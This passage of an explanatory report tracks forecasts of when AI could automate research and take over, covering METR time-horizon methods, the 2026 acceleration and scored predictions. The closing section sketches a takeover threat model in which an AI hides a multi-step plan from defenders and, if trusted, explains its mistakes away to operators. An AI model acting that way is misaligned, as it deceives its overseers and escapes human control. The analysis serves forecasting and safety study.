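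Incident reports come even later. They can reveal a pattern of smaller failures, but reporting the first serious loss of control won't help if it is irreversible.

According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025 would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various harmful AI incidents are, including loss of control. To produce a useful probability, the department would have to choose a time period, define the event and decide what to assume about the government's response.

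## What evidence has moved the estimates since 2020, and how have they fared?

In 2020 forecasters had few useful measurements of AI, so Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on biology. Her draft report estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" were ways of guessing how much computation the training would take. One was the computation a human brain does while growing up. Another was all the computation that evolution did in producing brains. Others were based on how much computation existing methods would need to train an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain.

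The anchors produced very different estimates, so Cotra assigned each a weight. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median date for the starting milestone was about 2050, which didn't include any time for AI to gain the means to take over.

Cotra now expects transformative AI much sooner. In her 2026 conversation with Lee, she thought it more likely than not that self-sufficient AI, which could run the world's mines and chip factories without people, would arrive within ten years. Such AI would surely count as transformative, so her median for transformative AI can't be later than about 2036. Like most other forecasters, she now reasons mostly from what AI systems can do in tests.

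### Language models, 2020 to 2023

Language models gave forecasters a trend to follow. Developers trained each generation with more computing power and more text, and the models kept getting better at tasks nobody had specifically trained them for. METR later worked out time horizons for these older systems: two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), nine seconds for GPT-3 (2020), and about five minutes for GPT-4 (2023). Anyone who had thought human-level AI would need a series of new discoveries now had to consider that more computing power and text might be enough.

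The forecasts that started with the latest dates changed the most. Between 2021 and early 2024, Lifland's median moved 22 years earlier and the Metaculus date for general AI about 25 years earlier. Kokotajlo had made most of his change by August 2021, so GPT-4 can't have caused it.

These results are evidence about when AI could do the work of researchers and engineers, but they provide almost no evidence about how long AI would then need to become capable of a takeover.

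### How METR measures a time horizon

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and they quickly became the most widely used evidence in the field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart. Forecasters who rely on the chart share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

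METR hires experienced programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, it estimates the time. It then has each AI attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). In March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.58.

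Because of the curve METR fits to its results, a model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its performance improves. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, or raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

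The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this matters less for forecasts than an error in the doubling time, which would lengthen or shorten the whole wait proportionally. If every horizon is twice too long and the true doubling time is four months, an extrapolated date is only four months too early.

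Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the trend in those years probably exaggerated how fast AI was improving. The easy stretch can't explain the rapid growth of 2026, when horizons were already many hours long.

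The programmers are also new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone familiar with the project, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### A disappointing summer

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, Grok 4. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. tdo (2025) posted the figures in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where readers compared them with the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. One reader noted that the fastest curve on the *AI 2027* team's graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Another noted that AI was forecast to score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software,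 by the end of August; the best score was about 75%.

The slower trend was a good reason for Greenblatt and Kokotajlo to push back their dates for the starting milestone that August. The longer delay in the AI Futures Model in December came mostly from correcting earlier mistakes, not from a slowdown in AI.

### The acceleration of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI would have by the end of the year. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by year's end. She chose a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

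Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon literally, because the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 could do 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Cotra now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

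Cotra also questioned whether horizons would mean much beyond that. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a year-long project usually consists of many shorter pieces of work. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some copies might act as managers, dividing up a project of any size and giving the pieces to other copies. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. To the extent that it does work, an Automated Coder would need a much shorter horizon than the one year Kokotajlo assumed in April, and would arrive earlier.

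By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It built harder ones, and on November 20 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes about 6.2 doublings. AI would get there in autumn 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in mid-2030 at seven months, the rate METR first reported.

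METR also tested tasks that call for judgment, and AI did worse on them. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An AI might be able to automate coding without being good at either task, but choosing research directions requires this kind of judgment. The 3.6-month figure is therefore better evidence about an Automated Coder than about a Superhuman AI Researcher.

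### What sped up Anthropic?

The largest revisions of the year came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The most direct evidence was Anthropic's own index of test scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence.

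Outsiders can't check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the people at both organizations who saw this evidence were unsure how to combine it.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. Nobody credits AI coding agents with the first acceleration, because they weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps the second acceleration came from the same improvement in training, made a year later at Anthropic.

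If AI caused the speedup, better AI should speed up progress again. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress may just continue at the new speed. Epoch AI also links an acceleration on several measures to the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that this acceleration may not extend beyond tasks such as mathematics and programming, where training can reward correct answers automatically.

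Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the finding's effect on the starting milestone from its effect on the lag. He moved his date for fully automated AI research much earlier, because AI was already better at research than he had realized and was improving faster. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. For that to happen, each step of a loop has to be strong enough:

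1. Better AI has to provide much more research labor. Davidson thought the report was strong evidence for this.
2. More labor has to produce more research on the same number of chips. A twofold speedup rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still become a serious problem later.
3. More research has to produce better AI. Davidson raised his estimate of this step only slightly.

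He added that people who doubt the first step should become more confident in the third, because progress sped up somehow. That doesn't follow if nostalgebraist is right, because a single improvement in training could have sped up progress once without strengthening the loop.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw more urgency in the same evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he emphasized that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and used a simple extrapolation to estimate that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without people. Seeing no bottlenecks at a twofold speedup is some evidence that AI could reach a threefold speedup, but little evidence that it could reach a fiftyfold speedup like Agent-4's in *AI 2027*.

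### A sudden fall in prediction error

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and developers measure their prediction errors as "loss". *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki published the results so that companies could compare their progress and agree on safety standards.

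In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

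In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, the company released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, the trend was unusually flat before the break and unusually steep after it, so neither part would be a good guide to 2027.

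It is also unclear how much a lower loss improves what AI can do. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki by publishing his own company's loss curve. The accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks such as writing code. Two general indexes of AI ability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, METR hypothesized that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

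If the faster fall lasts and translates into ability, it would bring the starting milestone forward. It might also shorten the lag, because a company whose pretraining improves this quickly can make more progress with the same chips. For now, the faster fall should change a forecast less than the time horizons do.

AI's results in mathematics led Patel to revise both the starting date and the lag. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. The results support the earlier starting date more strongly than the revised lag, because proofs, like code, can be checked, and many of the skills AI would need to surpass experts in every field can't be.

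### How the forecasts have done

Few takeover forecasts can be scored yet, but several forecasts of the underlying trends can.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* team, fastest curve | April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | A little over 1 hour in early 2026 |
| *AI 2027* team | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
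| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra | March 2026 | 50% horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8 |

The LEAP experts' forecast was too low. A model had reached their range before the survey closed, with almost eight months of the year left. METR finds that 80% horizons grow at about the same rate as 50% horizons. If 80% horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since May, the longest is now roughly 12 hours, three or four times what the experts expected. This estimate is extrapolated from a task set with few long tasks, and the choice of curve alone could change it by a factor of two, but a result inside the experts' range now looks very unlikely.

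In March, Cotra thought her January median was far too low, but METR's latest result is very close to it, and her revised forecast was nearly four times as high. The comparison isn't exact because METR had changed its tasks by November, and a model with a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks might have had a longer one on the old tasks. Still, she may have revised her forecast too much in response to one surprising model.

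*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. If 80% horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, they passed four hours around June 2026, about half a year later than on the team's fastest curve. In August 2026 the team made the opposite error, badly underestimating the research speedup that METR's estimate implied in November. Because the team has erred in both directions, a single miss is weak evidence of whether its dates for later milestones are too early or too late.

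Whether progress has been slow or fast also depends on the kind of work. Naam calculates that the 80%-success time horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. A factor of 110 is almost seven doublings, or about two years at METR's latest rate. Critics object that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of both. These objections could shrink the gap, but removing it would take a correction of more than 110-fold.

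### The ability that no test has measured

METR's time horizons are based on how long people take to complete tasks, so they can't be calculated for a world takeover, which nobody has ever completed. The test problems, such as a bug in a program, also stay the same while the AI works on them, whereas governments and rival AIs would change their defenses once they noticed an attack. An AI could therefore improve at every measured task while its chance of a successful takeover stayed the same, if the defenders improved just as quickly.

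Reliability would also matter more in a takeover than in coding. A coding agent that fails half the time is still useful, because it can try again and lose only computing time. An AI planning a takeover in secret might reveal itself with its first mistake. If a plan has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has only a 37% chance. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them. Taken literally, its curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds. The fit is too uncertain at that extreme to rely on the number, but it shows that a model with a 12-hour horizon is still far from dependable. But newer models are more capable, and an AI trusted by its operators might be able to explain a mistake away.

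The scores in the table also cover only the starting milestone. Nobody has observed AI going from automated research to superintelligence, or building an economy that runs without people, so nobody knows which forecasters are good at estimating how long those steps take. Suppose AI research is automated in 2028. One forecaster predicted that year and added a lag of two years, which puts takeover in 2030. Another predicted 2032 and added ten years, which puts it in 2042. The first forecaster has the better record, but only four of the 12 years between their takeover dates come from their predictions of automated research, the only part of the forecasts that will have been tested.
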